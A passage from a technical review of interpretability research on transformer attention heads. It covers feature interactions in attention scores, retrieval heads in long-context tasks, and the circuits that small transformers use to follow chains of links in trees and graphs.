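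The heads use the same rule for where to attend, but they seem to collect different information. The parts of the residual stream that their OV circuits read overlap about as much as those read by random matrices would, or slightly less. Together, the heads could move more information about the previous token than one head's bottleneck allows. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak.

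The same query piece also works with a second key piece, which is active on punctuation, line breaks and some common words such as "the". Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text, at distances that vary by head. So one head takes part in two behaviours, each of which involves several heads. A diagram whose units are heads would show several similar previous-token heads but not the computation they share.

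One of the layer's interactions is concentrated mostly in a single head, with a smaller share in a second. It pairs a query piece for verbs such as "is" and "seems" with key pieces for "it" and "there", which lets the model detect phrases such as "there is".

### Several functions in one head

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, split the QK matrices of Llama 3.2-1B into singular components and used an automated method to describe the text that activates each direction. In one layer 11 head, a component connects words about festivals with months and holidays, and the head uses it to attend from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween". Setting this component's strength to zero weakened that attention. Another component of the same head concerns places, with queries for phrases like "from [place]", so "holiday head" would be an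 incomplete label.

Cho and colleagues acknowledge that automated descriptions can sound plausible even for random directions, so labels like these need checking. Many parts also received a score of zero, meaning their descriptions did not predict when the directions were active. The decomposition also leaves out the rotation that encodes distance, so it gives the exact attention score only when a token attends to itself.

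Cho and colleagues also used the singular vectors to place heads in a continuous space instead of sorting them into named types. Heads close together in this space had only slightly more similar attention patterns than heads far apart, so we can't yet infer much about what a head does from its position.

### Attention scores as interactions between features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the content of the stream instead of the weights. They used sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream of Claude 3.5 Haiku as a sum of features, each with a direction $f$ and an activation $a$, plus a constant and an error. The attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of features:

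$$x_i^{T} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{m,n} a_m^{(i)} a_n^{(j)}\, f_m^{T} W_{QK} f_n + \text{terms with the constant and the error}$$

A large term means that something at the current position and something at the earlier position together attract attention. The researchers also calculated how much each head contributes to the influence of one feature on another.

The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", which looks like ordinary induction. The heads involved, roughly 3–10% of the total, combine a preference for any name with a preference for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", only in these heads' attention computation, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. When they also froze the attention of all other heads, they could get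 the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads, presumably because some of the other heads normally compensate.

The earlier step, which copies "Aunt" onto the first "Sally", also depends on content. The heads attend from a first name to a title before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr", whereas the textbook previous-token head uses position alone. Kamath and colleagues did not analyse position, so these heads may use it as well.

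When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", at least two feature matches support attention from the final "Mary" to "Sue". The feature for "Mary" matches a feature on "Sue" for the token after "Mary", and the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name, which is present on both tokens, matches itself. Pairing a feature from one match with a feature from the other contributes little, so the matches operate independently and in parallel, which an induction diagram with one arrow between two heads would not show.

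The method only partly explains where a head attends because it breaks down the score of one position at a time, while the softmax makes positions compete. The researchers still look for important competitors by hand. The error terms can also hide part of the mechanism. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores in a related way and reports how much of each score its features leave unexplained.

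Studying features without heads can also leave a model's answer unexplained. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, features at "banana" strongly influence the judgement, and differences in these features do not explain the opposite answers. But different heads carry that influence in each case. One group attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another does so when they clash. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same two groups of heads distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

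## Retrieval heads in long contexts

The name circuit works within a sentence or two, but language models also answer questions about reports and books of tens of thousands of tokens, where the one relevant sentence may be anywhere. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* that a small set of attention heads, which they called retrieval heads, is mostly responsible for retrieving the relevant information from long texts. Later researchers have disputed how to identify these heads and how much depends on any one of them.

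### The needle test and the retrieval score

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers insert a short statement (the needle) into a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and ask a question that the needle answers. In one test by Wu and colleagues, the needle was a statement that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. They checked by hand that the models could not answer from memory, so a correct answer had to come from the text.

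At each step of the answer, the researchers look at the token that receives a head's largest attention weight. The head counts as copying if that token is in the needle and is also the token the model generates. If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, then

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on any sunny day" and each of its ten words is a single token. If a head's attention peaks on the right word at every step except "Dolores" and "Park", it copies eight of the ten tokens and scores 0.8.

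Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was at least 0.1. About 3–6% of heads qualified in each model, while 45–73% never copied a needle token. The remaining heads copied occasionally, so the count depends heavily on the cut-off. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a cut-off of 0.01, which many more heads meet.

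The models came from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen 1.5 families and included both base models and versions trained further for longer texts or for chat. A base model's head scores correlated with those of its variants at above 0.8, so the later training mostly kept the same retrieval heads. Between families, the correlation was below 0.1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to different training recipes, but the correlation should be low anyway, because head 5 of a layer in one model has no particular counterpart in another.

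In a version of Llama-2-7B trained for long texts, 12 heads copied at least one needle token in every test. Weaker heads responded only to certain phrases, such as "in Dolores Park".

### Masking retrieval heads

When the researchers masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads lowered the scores much less. With only the strongest retrieval heads masked, models often produced part of the needle, such as the sandwich without the park. With more masked, they produced fluent but false answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.

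Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on questions about recent news articles. Masking retrieval heads lowered its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, by 9.2% in one reported result and 23.1% in the other. Masking random heads had no significant effect.

They then gave the same model mathematics, general-knowledge and multi-step questions. When the model had to answer immediately, masking either kind of head made little difference. When it wrote a chain of thought first, masking retrieval heads lowered its performance considerably, and the written steps often missed important details from the question. Writing these steps requires the model to look back at earlier text, while an immediate answer may come mostly from knowledge stored in the weights.

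### What the score shares with induction

An induction head can get a high retrieval score without responding to the question. After the model writes "sandwich", the head attends to "in", the next word in the needle, and counts as copying it when the model generates "in". In the ten-word example, the head could copy every word after "eat" and score 0.9. Its score would probably be lower, because words like "in" also occur throughout the haystack and compete for attention. This would lower the score less for heads that match several tokens in a row.

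Induction scores, such as the one in *FlexModel* (2023), measure how heads behave on repeated random tokens, which contain no question. They can therefore miss a head that uses the question to find where the answer begins, even though only such a head can start copying the answer.

Wu and colleagues describe retrieval heads as redirecting information according to context, whereas induction heads infer a pattern. But they did not measure how strongly their retrieval heads perform induction, so their results do not show how many of those heads do both.

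### Retrieval without copying

Many questions about a document have answers that don't repeat its wording. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, object that a score based on strict copying can miss heads that a model uses to paraphrase a passage or reason about it. Their alternative measures how much attention a head pays from the words of the question $q$ to the relevant passage $d^*$:

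$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in d^*} A^{h}_{ij}$$

They average this over fewer than 130 realistic examples in which someone has marked the relevant passages, then select the highest-scoring heads. This method doesn't require the answers.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top 32 heads by this measure and the top 32 by the retrieval score had only eight in common. Masking the query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the heads with the highest retrieval scores did much less damage. The new measure therefore identified heads that mattered more for the needle test, even though the retrieval score was defined using that test.

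The researchers also use the selected heads for search, dividing a long text into passages and ranking them by how much attention these heads pay to each one from the question. To correct for passages that attract attention regardless of the question, they subtract the attention each passage receives from a meaningless query, "N/A". On LongMemEval, a test of recall from long chat histories, they compare sets of 16 heads with one another and with the full set.

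| Heads used for ranking | Llama-3.1-8B: relevant passages found | Qwen2.5-7B: relevant passages found |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.8% | 57.2% |
| All heads in the model | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| Original retrieval heads | 81.5% | 70.7% |
| Query-focused, selected on needle tests | 83.4% | 79.7% |
| Query-focused, selected on chat histories | 85.6% | 83.2% |

The fourth row changes only the score, and the last row also changes the examples used to select heads. Both changes helped. When Llama-3.1-8B received only the top-ranked passages instead of the full text, its accuracy rose by over 10% on LongMemEval and on CLIPPER, a benchmark for checking claims about books.

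Both scores still rely on attention, which is only half of what a head does. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) also accounts for the OV circuit. In its example, the answer to a question is "Yuki", and two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower". One puts 0.30 of its attention there but adds nothing to the logit of "Yuki". The other puts only 0.08 there but adds 1.3, so an attention-based score would choose the wrong head.

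If $u_y$ is the unembedding vector of the answer token, position $j$ contributes

$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\, u_y^{T} W_{OV}\, x_j$$

to its logit, leaving normalisation aside. A head's score is the total contribution from the needle minus the contribution from a stretch of the surrounding text, scaled to the same length. Subtracting the second term removes credit for heads that raise the answer's logit wherever they attend.

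NoLiMa is a needle test in which the model has to work out the answer from the needle's meaning. Disabling the top 50 of these heads, by replacing each head's query with an average one, reduced the overlap between Qwen3-8B's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero. Removing 50 of the original retrieval heads left it at 0.292. Simple arithmetic and recall of stored facts stayed intact.

Gema and colleagues also removed heads that strongly raise the answer's logit from text outside the needle, and performance barely changed. This suggests that the damage from removing the selected heads is not simply the result of removing heads that raise that logit. Another control used the same subtraction but counted only attention. It was weaker than the full score in three of the six models and similar in two, but in Gemma-3-27B it selected heads whose removal did more damage once 20 or more were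 removed. Including the OV circuit therefore made the selection more reliable, though not better in every model.

The resulting heads were mostly in late layers in the Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-27B. In the larger models that Olsson and colleagues studied, most induction heads were in the first half of the layers. This suggests that later heads do more of the non-literal retrieval, but the comparison is between different models, and the score is biased towards heads with a direct path to the logits. Activation patching in two models also pointed to late layers, but only two or three of its ten strongest heads were also in the top ten by the new score. Gema and colleagues therefore claim only that their heads matter as a group, not that each one is essential.

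### Different heads at different steps

A fixed list also doesn't show how the active heads change from one word to the next. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the copying test separately at every step of an answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at each step, but 238 copied at least once.

Lin and colleagues compared the active heads with a fixed list of the highest-scoring heads, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. The index was 0.35 for the top 20 and 0.12 for the top 100. The top 100 therefore contains nearly all 13 active heads, since the index would be only 13/100, or 0.13, if it contained every one. This contradicts their conclusion that even the longer list misses most of the active heads. The model appears to use different members of a fairly stable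 pool.

Lin and colleagues also masked the heads active at each step and had the model generate the token again. This did much more damage than masking the same number of heads from the fixed list, but the comparison favours the active heads, because the researchers chose them after seeing which token the model was about to copy. As they masked more active heads, other heads began to copy, including an average of 4.5 to 7 of the top 20. Despite this self-repair, accuracy fell to zero once they had masked 20 active heads.

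According to *PeekKV* (2026), the most important heads also change between reading the prompt and generating the answer. This may partly explain the small overlap between query-focused and original retrieval heads, since query-focused heads are scored by attention from the question and the original ones by attention during generation.

### Training with retrieval heads masked

*From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) trains a model to prefer its normal answer to each user request over one generated with its retrieval heads masked. The rationale is that if retrieval heads support good answers about long texts, answers generated without them could serve as examples of what to avoid. The training requests averaged 64 tokens and the answers 495, far shorter than the texts in the evaluation.

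HELMET, their main benchmark, combines seven kinds of long-text task. The table gives average scores with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

| Source of the answers to avoid | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| Same model, retrieval heads masked | 48.68 | 45.62 |
| Same model, equally many non-retrieval heads masked | 47.19 | 45.48 |
| Same model, random heads masked | 47.04 | 45.86 |
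| A smaller model | 47.53 | 45.51 |

Masking retrieval heads improved Llama's score by 2.28 points. Masking other heads produced about a third of that gain, so the choice of heads accounts for roughly 1.5 points. The largest relative improvements were in writing answers with citations (from 3.09 to 5.25) and ranking passages (from 13.73 to 18.16). For Qwen, masking random heads worked slightly better than masking retrieval heads at this length, but at shorter lengths masking retrieval heads did at least as well as every alternative. Two Olmo-3 models also improved, one only slightly.

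Ma and Okazaki found larger gains in models whose retrieval scores were concentrated in fewer heads. This fits their explanation, because masking a few heads removes less of a model's retrieval ability when many other heads share it. However, four models are too few to establish the relation. The method trains the model on whole answers and doesn't act directly on particular heads, so better benchmark scores don't show that the retrieval heads themselves became stronger.

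### Retrieval depends on heads acting together

A small share of heads can be responsible for retrieval even when no single head is important alone. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, found this pattern while studying quantisation, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory and computation. They rounded the inputs to every linear layer to four bits, then restored the original outputs of selected attention heads and measured how much of the right answer's lost log-probability returned.

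In the retrieval task, the model was given 16 pairs of random tokens and had to output the partner of one token. In the induction task, it had to continue a repeated sequence. For each task, the researchers ranked heads by an estimate of how much restoring each one would help.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction: heads that help when restored alone | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
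| Retrieval: heads that help when restored alone | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Retrieval: loss recovered by restoring 30 heads together | 71% | 74% | 59% |

Restoring one head is a form of denoising, which recovers nothing if the task needs several heads at once. The results suggest that retrieval does need several, whereas restoring a single induction head recovers a measurable part of the loss. Restoring single connections between the top heads never helped retrieval. A few connections helped induction, but hardly more than chance would produce, so the experiment did not map a circuit for either task.

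Thirty heads are 3–7% of the heads in these models, close to the share that Wu and colleagues called retrieval heads. The finding is therefore consistent with retrieval being concentrated in a small minority of heads, but it is evidence against one or two heads explaining it. The experiment used short lists of random tokens, on which even the unrounded Qwen3-4B was right only about half the time. It also identifies the heads through which rounding causes errors, which may differ from the heads that matter most in normal use.

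### Finding an item and using it

A model can answer wrongly even when a head finds the right item. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, October 2026) studies this with the N-back task, a standard test of human memory. The model sees a series of letters and must report whether the current one matches the letter $N$ places earlier. For example, in "t, r, t", the final letter is a match when $N$ is 2. The hardest cases are lures, where the same letter appeared at a nearby but wrong distance.

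Gong tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters and used activation patching to find the heads that carried the task. When a model missed a true match, these heads usually still attended to the right letter, attending elsewhere on 16% of misses at $N = 2$ and 7–8% at $N = 3$ and 4. When a model wrongly accepted a lure, they mostly attended to the lure, as letter-matching heads would. But a simple classifier could use the model's residual stream to distinguish lures from true matches almost perfectly, so the model had computed the distinction but made little use of it in its answer.

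Gong then compared three interventions using $d'$, a measure of sensitivity that is 0 at chance and rises as a model better separates matches from non-matches.

| Intervention | Median change in $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Replace the outputs of the ten most important heads with averages | −0.93 |
| Sharpen the attention of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the information about which letters the other items were | +0.60 |

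Replacing the outputs of the ten heads worsened performance by about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models but by only 0.21 in Qwen2.5-14B. Gong concludes that larger models spread the task over more heads. But ten heads are a much smaller fraction of the heads in a large model, so the result does not show that larger models need a larger fraction of their heads for the task.

Removing information about the other letters, the distractors, helped more in larger models. In Qwen2.5-14B at $N = 3$, $d'$ rose from 1.60 to 3.38. Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. The distractors' content reaches the decision through many heads, so sharpening three heads removes only a small part of it. Removing the distractors' information tests the cause but is not a practical remedy, because sparing the correct item requires knowing where it is.

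Sharper attention can help in other tasks. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu sharpened the attention of 30 heads in the unrounded Qwen3-4B, its accuracy on the lists of random pairs rose from 52% to 61%. Part of the difficulty was attending strongly enough to the right pair, whereas in the N-back task the heads usually attended to the right letter already.

Zhang and colleagues found a gap between locating and using information in natural text as well. On the claims about books, the query-focused heads of Llama-3.2-3B placed 94.6% of the relevant chapters in the top five, compared with 98.2% for Llama-3.1-70B. When each model received only its own top five chapters, the smaller one judged 24.4% of the claims correctly and the larger one 74.1%. Distractors may explain some of this difference, but the smaller model may also lack the reasoning needed to check a claim against several chapters.

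## Following a chain of links in small trained transformers

A retrieval head copies something already in the text. Some questions require several lookups in a row, because the result of one determines the next. If Ann reports to Ben and Ben reports to Cal, finding the boss of Ann's boss takes one lookup for Ben and another for Cal. Researchers have worked out how attention heads do this in transformers with three to six layers, trained only on this kind of task.

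### Finding a path through a tree

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer trained to find paths in trees with 16 numbered nodes. Each node has at most two children, and every node except the root has exactly one parent. The prompt lists the 15 links in shuffled order, each as a parent token followed by a child token, and then gives the goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf (a node without children). The model must write the nodes on the path from the root to the goal.

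The model has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it reached 99.7% accuracy on 15,000 new ones. It had seen only a tiny fraction of the possible trees, so memorisation can't explain this result.

The first step from the root is often the hardest. If the root has two children, the goal lies below only one of them, and the root's own links don't show which. Climbing from the goal is easier because each node has only one parent. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical follow-up, also argues that finding the path down requires finding the path up first. But the model has to start its answer at the root, so it must climb from the goal inside its layers before it writes anything.

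### Climbing one level per layer

At each child's position, the layer 1 head attends to the previous token, which is the parent, and copies it, so a single position holds the whole link. At the last position, the same head copies the goal.

The researchers checked this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from the activations at one position. They scored the probes by F1, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. At a child's position, F1 for identifying the whole link rose from 0.11 before layer 1 to 1.00 after it. At the parent's position, it rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, because a position can't attend to later tokens. At the positions where the model writes its path, F1 for identifying the goal rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

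From layer 2 on, the head at the last position attends to the link whose child is the most recently found node, and copies the parent stored there. Brinkmann and colleagues call these heads deduction heads. A deduction head finds a position by the token at it and copies the token before it, which is the reverse of what an induction head does.

In an invented example with a seven-node tree, the prompt lists the links D F, A C, B E, A B, C G and B D, followed by the goal F and the root A.

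| Layer | Position the head attends to from the end of the prompt | Node it copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal | F |
| 2 | F in the link D F | D |
| 3 | D in the link B D | B |
| 4 | B in the link A B | A |

The climb has now reached A, where the path starts, so the next node must be B. After writing B, the model climbs from F again at the new position, and this time it needs one layer fewer. If $c_\ell$ is the node that layer $\ell$ copies to the last position, then

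$$c_1 = \text{goal}, \qquad c_\ell = \text{parent}(c_{\ell-1})$$

so a model with $L$ layers can climb $L-1$ links, which is five in this model.

Each level needs its own layer because layer 3 searches for the result that layer 2 writes. In Brinkmann and colleagues' formula for layer 2, a query containing the goal that layer 1 copied is compared with the child's own embedding, which no earlier head wrote. By Elhage and colleagues' definitions, this comparison is Q-composition and copying the stored parent is V-composition, although Brinkmann and colleagues attribute deduction heads to K-composition.

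The strongest evidence for the climb comes from causal scrubbing. If the head in layer $\ell$ writes the node that is $\ell-1$ links above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between trees that share that node. Swapping these outputs preserved close to 100% of the model's performance on paths of up to five links. A score of 0% corresponds to the loss from guessing uniformly among all 35 tokens in the vocabulary. Guessing between two children would score about 80%, so only a result near 100% indicates that the model still picks the right child.

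On longer paths, the same hypothesis explained most of what the heads in the first four layers do. It failed for the last two layers, where swapping the outputs made the model confidently wrong.

### Paths longer than the layers allow

A path in these trees can have up to 15 links. When the goal is more than five links away, the model also uses climbs from other nodes, which it carries out in parallel at positions that Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. These are tokens whose content the model doesn't need, such as commas, or has already copied elsewhere.

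In layer 1, the model assigns each register position a node as a subgoal, and the next layers trace a path up the tree from that node. The node depends mostly on the position. Position 36, for example, usually gets node 6, unless node 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the list. The register positions come before the goal in the prompt, so the model computes these partial paths whether or not they turn out to be useful.

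Suppose the last position holds the path from node 9 up through 5 to 2, and a register position holds the path from 2 up through 8 to 4. Both paths contain node 2, so copying the register's path to the last position extends the last position's path to node 4.

A probe that read these partial paths from the register positions after layer 4 had an F1 score of 0.93. The researchers had inferred the paths from the attention patterns, so the score confirms that the heads copied what they attended to. To test whether later layers use the paths, they replaced the activations at the register positions after layer 4 with those from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four links away, very little at five, and a large effect beyond that. So the partial paths matter, but the circuit that joins them remains unknown.

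The model also has a shortcut for cases where climbing isn't enough. The heads in the last two layers attend to every link except those that start at the current node. Each of these links lowers its child's logit and raises its parent's. Nodes already on the path also lower their own logits.

| Node | Raised as a parent | Lowered as a child | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child of the current node, with children of its own | Yes | No | Higher |
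| Child of the current node, without children | No | No | Little change |
| Any other node with children | Yes | Yes | Little change |
| Any other leaf | No | Yes | Lower |

The shortcut uses output suppression to favour a child that has children of its own, whether or not it leads to the goal. This works well on long paths. A path of ten links uses 11 of the 16 nodes, leaving five for side branches, so the wrong child is often a leaf. If neither child is a leaf, the shortcut can't identify the right one. Probe results support the timing. The F1 score for identifying the current node's children was 0 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6.

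The model was trained on shuffled lists, but the researchers analysed it only on lists ordered from the leaves up to the root. Preliminary observations suggested that other orders involve similar mechanisms with different register positions.

### Repeating the tree experiment

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, repeated the experiment and found two problems in the published code. The code computed accuracy for each token instead of for the whole path. It also generated biased trees, in which a link whose parent was not on the main path always went from a lower number to a higher one. Any link from a higher number to a lower one therefore had to start on the main path.

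They fixed both problems and used one token per node, instead of separate tokens for a node as parent and as child. The new model reached 99.9% accuracy, and they confirmed that it works backward from the goal. The bias mattered much more when they trained models without showing them the full path. These models reached 80–90% accuracy on the biased trees but only 50–60% without the bias.

Maltoni and Ferrara also trained a two-layer attention-only model on the same task. After 50 passes through the training data, its accuracy was 54%. When they reversed the task, so that the model had to write the path from the leaf to the root, accuracy reached 99.7% after two passes. In that direction, the model can find each new node with a single lookup from the one it has just written. The original task is therefore hard for a shallow model because the model must follow the chain before it can write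 the first step, not because the chain is long.

### Two hops among distractors

*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied shorter chains with more distractions. Each prompt contains five chains of the form A → B, B → C, and ends with the first node of one of them. The model must give that chain's last node, which takes two hops, one for each link. Links from different chains can be mixed, but each chain's A → B always comes before its B → C. The labels change from prompt to prompt, so the model can't memorise the links.

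Their transformer has three layers with one head each. Skipping all its MLP layers barely changed its accuracy, so they contribute almost nothing. The trained model solves the task with what the researchers call the sequential query mechanism, which extends the two-head induction circuit by one layer.

They compare this with what they call the double induction mechanism, a design from *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024).

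| Layer | Sequential query (found in training) | Double induction (not found) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each token stores the one before it, so B stores A and C stores B | Same |
| 2 | The final A finds the B that stores A, and copies B | C finds the earlier B, and copies the A stored there |
| 3 | The final A uses the copied B to find the C that stores B, and copies C | The final A finds the C that now stores A, and copies C |

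In the sequential mechanism, all computation after layer 1 happens at the final token. Each later layer adds one hop, so $k$ hops need $k+1$ layers. In double induction, the model joins the two links at C's position, before the question, so the final token needs only one lookup.

Double induction needs fewer layers for long chains, but Guo and colleagues note that training produced the other mechanism even for two hops. Both mechanisms need three layers for two hops, so their experiment doesn't show that training produces the less efficient mechanism when chains are long enough for double induction to need fewer layers.

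### How many layers a chain needs

Double induction saves layers by joining partial results. Let $p_m(i)$ be the position reached from position $i$ after $m$ hops. If every position already stores its own result for $m$ hops, one more lookup doubles the distance:

$$p_{2m}(i) = p_m\big(p_m(i)\big)$$

Sanford and colleagues prove that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for $k$ hops, where the brackets mean rounding down.

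| Hops | Layers, one hop at a time | Layers, with doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 16 | 17 | 6 |

They also show that, under a widely used conjecture about parallel computing, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$ unless the model is very wide.

Training can find the doubling mechanism. Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on a mixture of chains with up to 16 hops. Four-layer models handled up to four hops, five-layer models up to eight, and six-layer models up to 16, as the formula predicts. Their attention patterns also resembled the design. Unlike the models in Guo and colleagues' experiment, these had too few layers to follow the longer chains one hop at a time. They also had to give an answer at every position, which makes partial results useful throughout the text.

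The tree model falls between the two mechanisms. With doubling, five layers would be enough for 15 links, but the six-layer model climbs one link at a time and joins partial paths only near the end. The order of the links may be one reason, because doubling requires the position that holds a link to read the link above it. In a shuffled list, that link comes later about half the time, and the position can't read it.

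Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, report doubling in a model without this restriction, where every token can attend to every other. They trained six-layer models to find the next step towards a goal in directed graphs, in which a node can have several parents but no path leads back to its start. At each node's position, the models stored a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets to cover longer distances. The models had more trouble learning the task on larger graphs, so a mechanism that fits within a model's layers can still be hard to learn. Adding parameters didn't solve the problem, and neither did letting the model write intermediate steps.

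Trees are also easier to search than general directed graphs. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, point out that a tree has at most one path between two nodes, whereas general directed graphs can contain cycles and dead ends. Searching such a graph requires keeping track of visited nodes and turning back when a branch fails. They prove that a transformer with $k \ge 3$ layers can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ links ahead during this search, or nine links with six layers. This proof shows that suitable weights exist. A separate proof that training can find a search procedure covers only two-layer models with carefully chosen training data.

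### From guessing to following the chain

In about the first 400 training steps, Guo and colleagues' model learned to name the end of a chain, but it gave all five ends about the same probability. Its accuracy rose abruptly at around step 800, and it soon solved the task almost perfectly.

When the model guesses, the final token attends equally to every token that comes second in a link. Each of these tokens raises its own logit and lowers the logits of tokens that came first in earlier links. B comes second in one link and first in another, so the two effects cancel. C only comes second, so its logit stays high. Like the shortcut in the tree model, this narrows the candidates without following the chain.

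To find out what causes the jump, the researchers simulated the sequential query mechanism on its own, with one parameter for each layer:

$$w_1 = S(\alpha, N), \qquad w_2 = S(\beta w_1, 2N), \qquad w_3 = S(\gamma w_1 w_2, 2N)$$

Here $S(u,M) = e^u/(e^u+M)$ is the attention that a position with score $u$ receives alongside $M$ positions with score 0. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ measure how well each layer attends to the right position. The loss depends only on $w_3$.

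The last lookup depends on both earlier ones. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are each 0.02, raising $\gamma$ by 1 raises the last attention score by only 0.0004, compared with 1 if both weights were 1. At first, therefore, changing any one parameter can reduce the loss only slightly, but once all three have grown, each makes the others more useful.

In the simulation, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. As the researchers had predicted, there was no slow early improvement, because the simulation leaves out the guessing mechanism. This shows that the sequential mechanism alone can produce a jump. It is weaker evidence about what causes the jump in the transformer itself, because the researchers did not block the mechanism there to see whether the jump disappeared.

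### Comparison with pretrained language models

Some pretrained models still behave as if they were picking a chain at random. Guo and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B short passages about family relations, places, languages, species and time zones. In one template, A is the mother of B, B is the mother of C, and the model must complete "Therefore, A is the grandmother of". Adding one distracting chain halved the probability of the right answer, making it about as likely as the end of the distracting chain.

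The researchers then trained Llama-2-7B further on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each. Afterwards, it gave the right answer a high probability even with four distracting chains. They had predicted this because the sequential query mechanism works for any number of chains. The small and large models change in similar ways, but this doesn't establish that they use the same circuit, because double induction also works for any number of chains and the researchers didn't trace the heads in Llama-2-7B.

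With one distracting chain, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B gave similar results to Llama-2-7B. With more distracting chains, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer a higher probability than Llama-2-7B did, while OLMo-7B gave it a lower one. Guo and colleagues suggest that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B may be close to the jump, but this is speculative without evidence from earlier and later stages of their training.

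There are good reasons to expect larger models to follow links differently. Maltoni and Ferrara warn that a small transformer's ability to solve a logical problem doesn't imply that larger ones solve it the same way. In the small experiments, each node is one token and the two ends of a link are neighbours, so layer 1 can store a link by attending to the previous position. In ordinary text, a name may have several tokens and a link may be spread over a whole sentence. The small models also have one head per layer and a single task, which leaves few ways to arrange the computation. A language model has many heads per layer and uses them for many tasks.

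The training data can also determine whether a model learns to follow links. In another experiment, Maltoni and Ferrara trained a two-layer model to judge whether a set of implications connects one letter to another. In an early version of the data, every negative example contained one more distinct letter than the positive ones. The model learned to count letters, and they found no sign of induction heads.

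Saparov and colleagues found a similar dependence in their graphs. In simple random graphs, the model usually has to look only one or two steps ahead, and a model trained on them did poorly when it had to look further. Training on graphs with an even mix of distances gave nearly perfect results. A model trained on distances up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer. Ordinary text doesn't have such a balanced mix, so a language model may learn shortcuts where these small models learned to search. It can also answer some questions from facts stored in its weights, which the artificial tasks rule out by changing the links in every prompt.

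## Propositional logic in Mistral and Gemma

In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) traced how the pretrained models Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B begin their answers to short problems in propositional logic, the logic of statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "implies". They report that a few attention heads solve the problem in steps, and that these steps mostly start after the model has read the question. The evidence for the steps is fairly strong, but the evidence about when they start is weaker because of how the researchers searched for the heads.

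### The first word of a proof

In one problem, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". A is true, B is false and D is true, and the task is to find the truth value of C. The prompt begins with several solved examples that use the shortest possible proof, and the models answer in the same style: "A is true. A or B implies C; C True."

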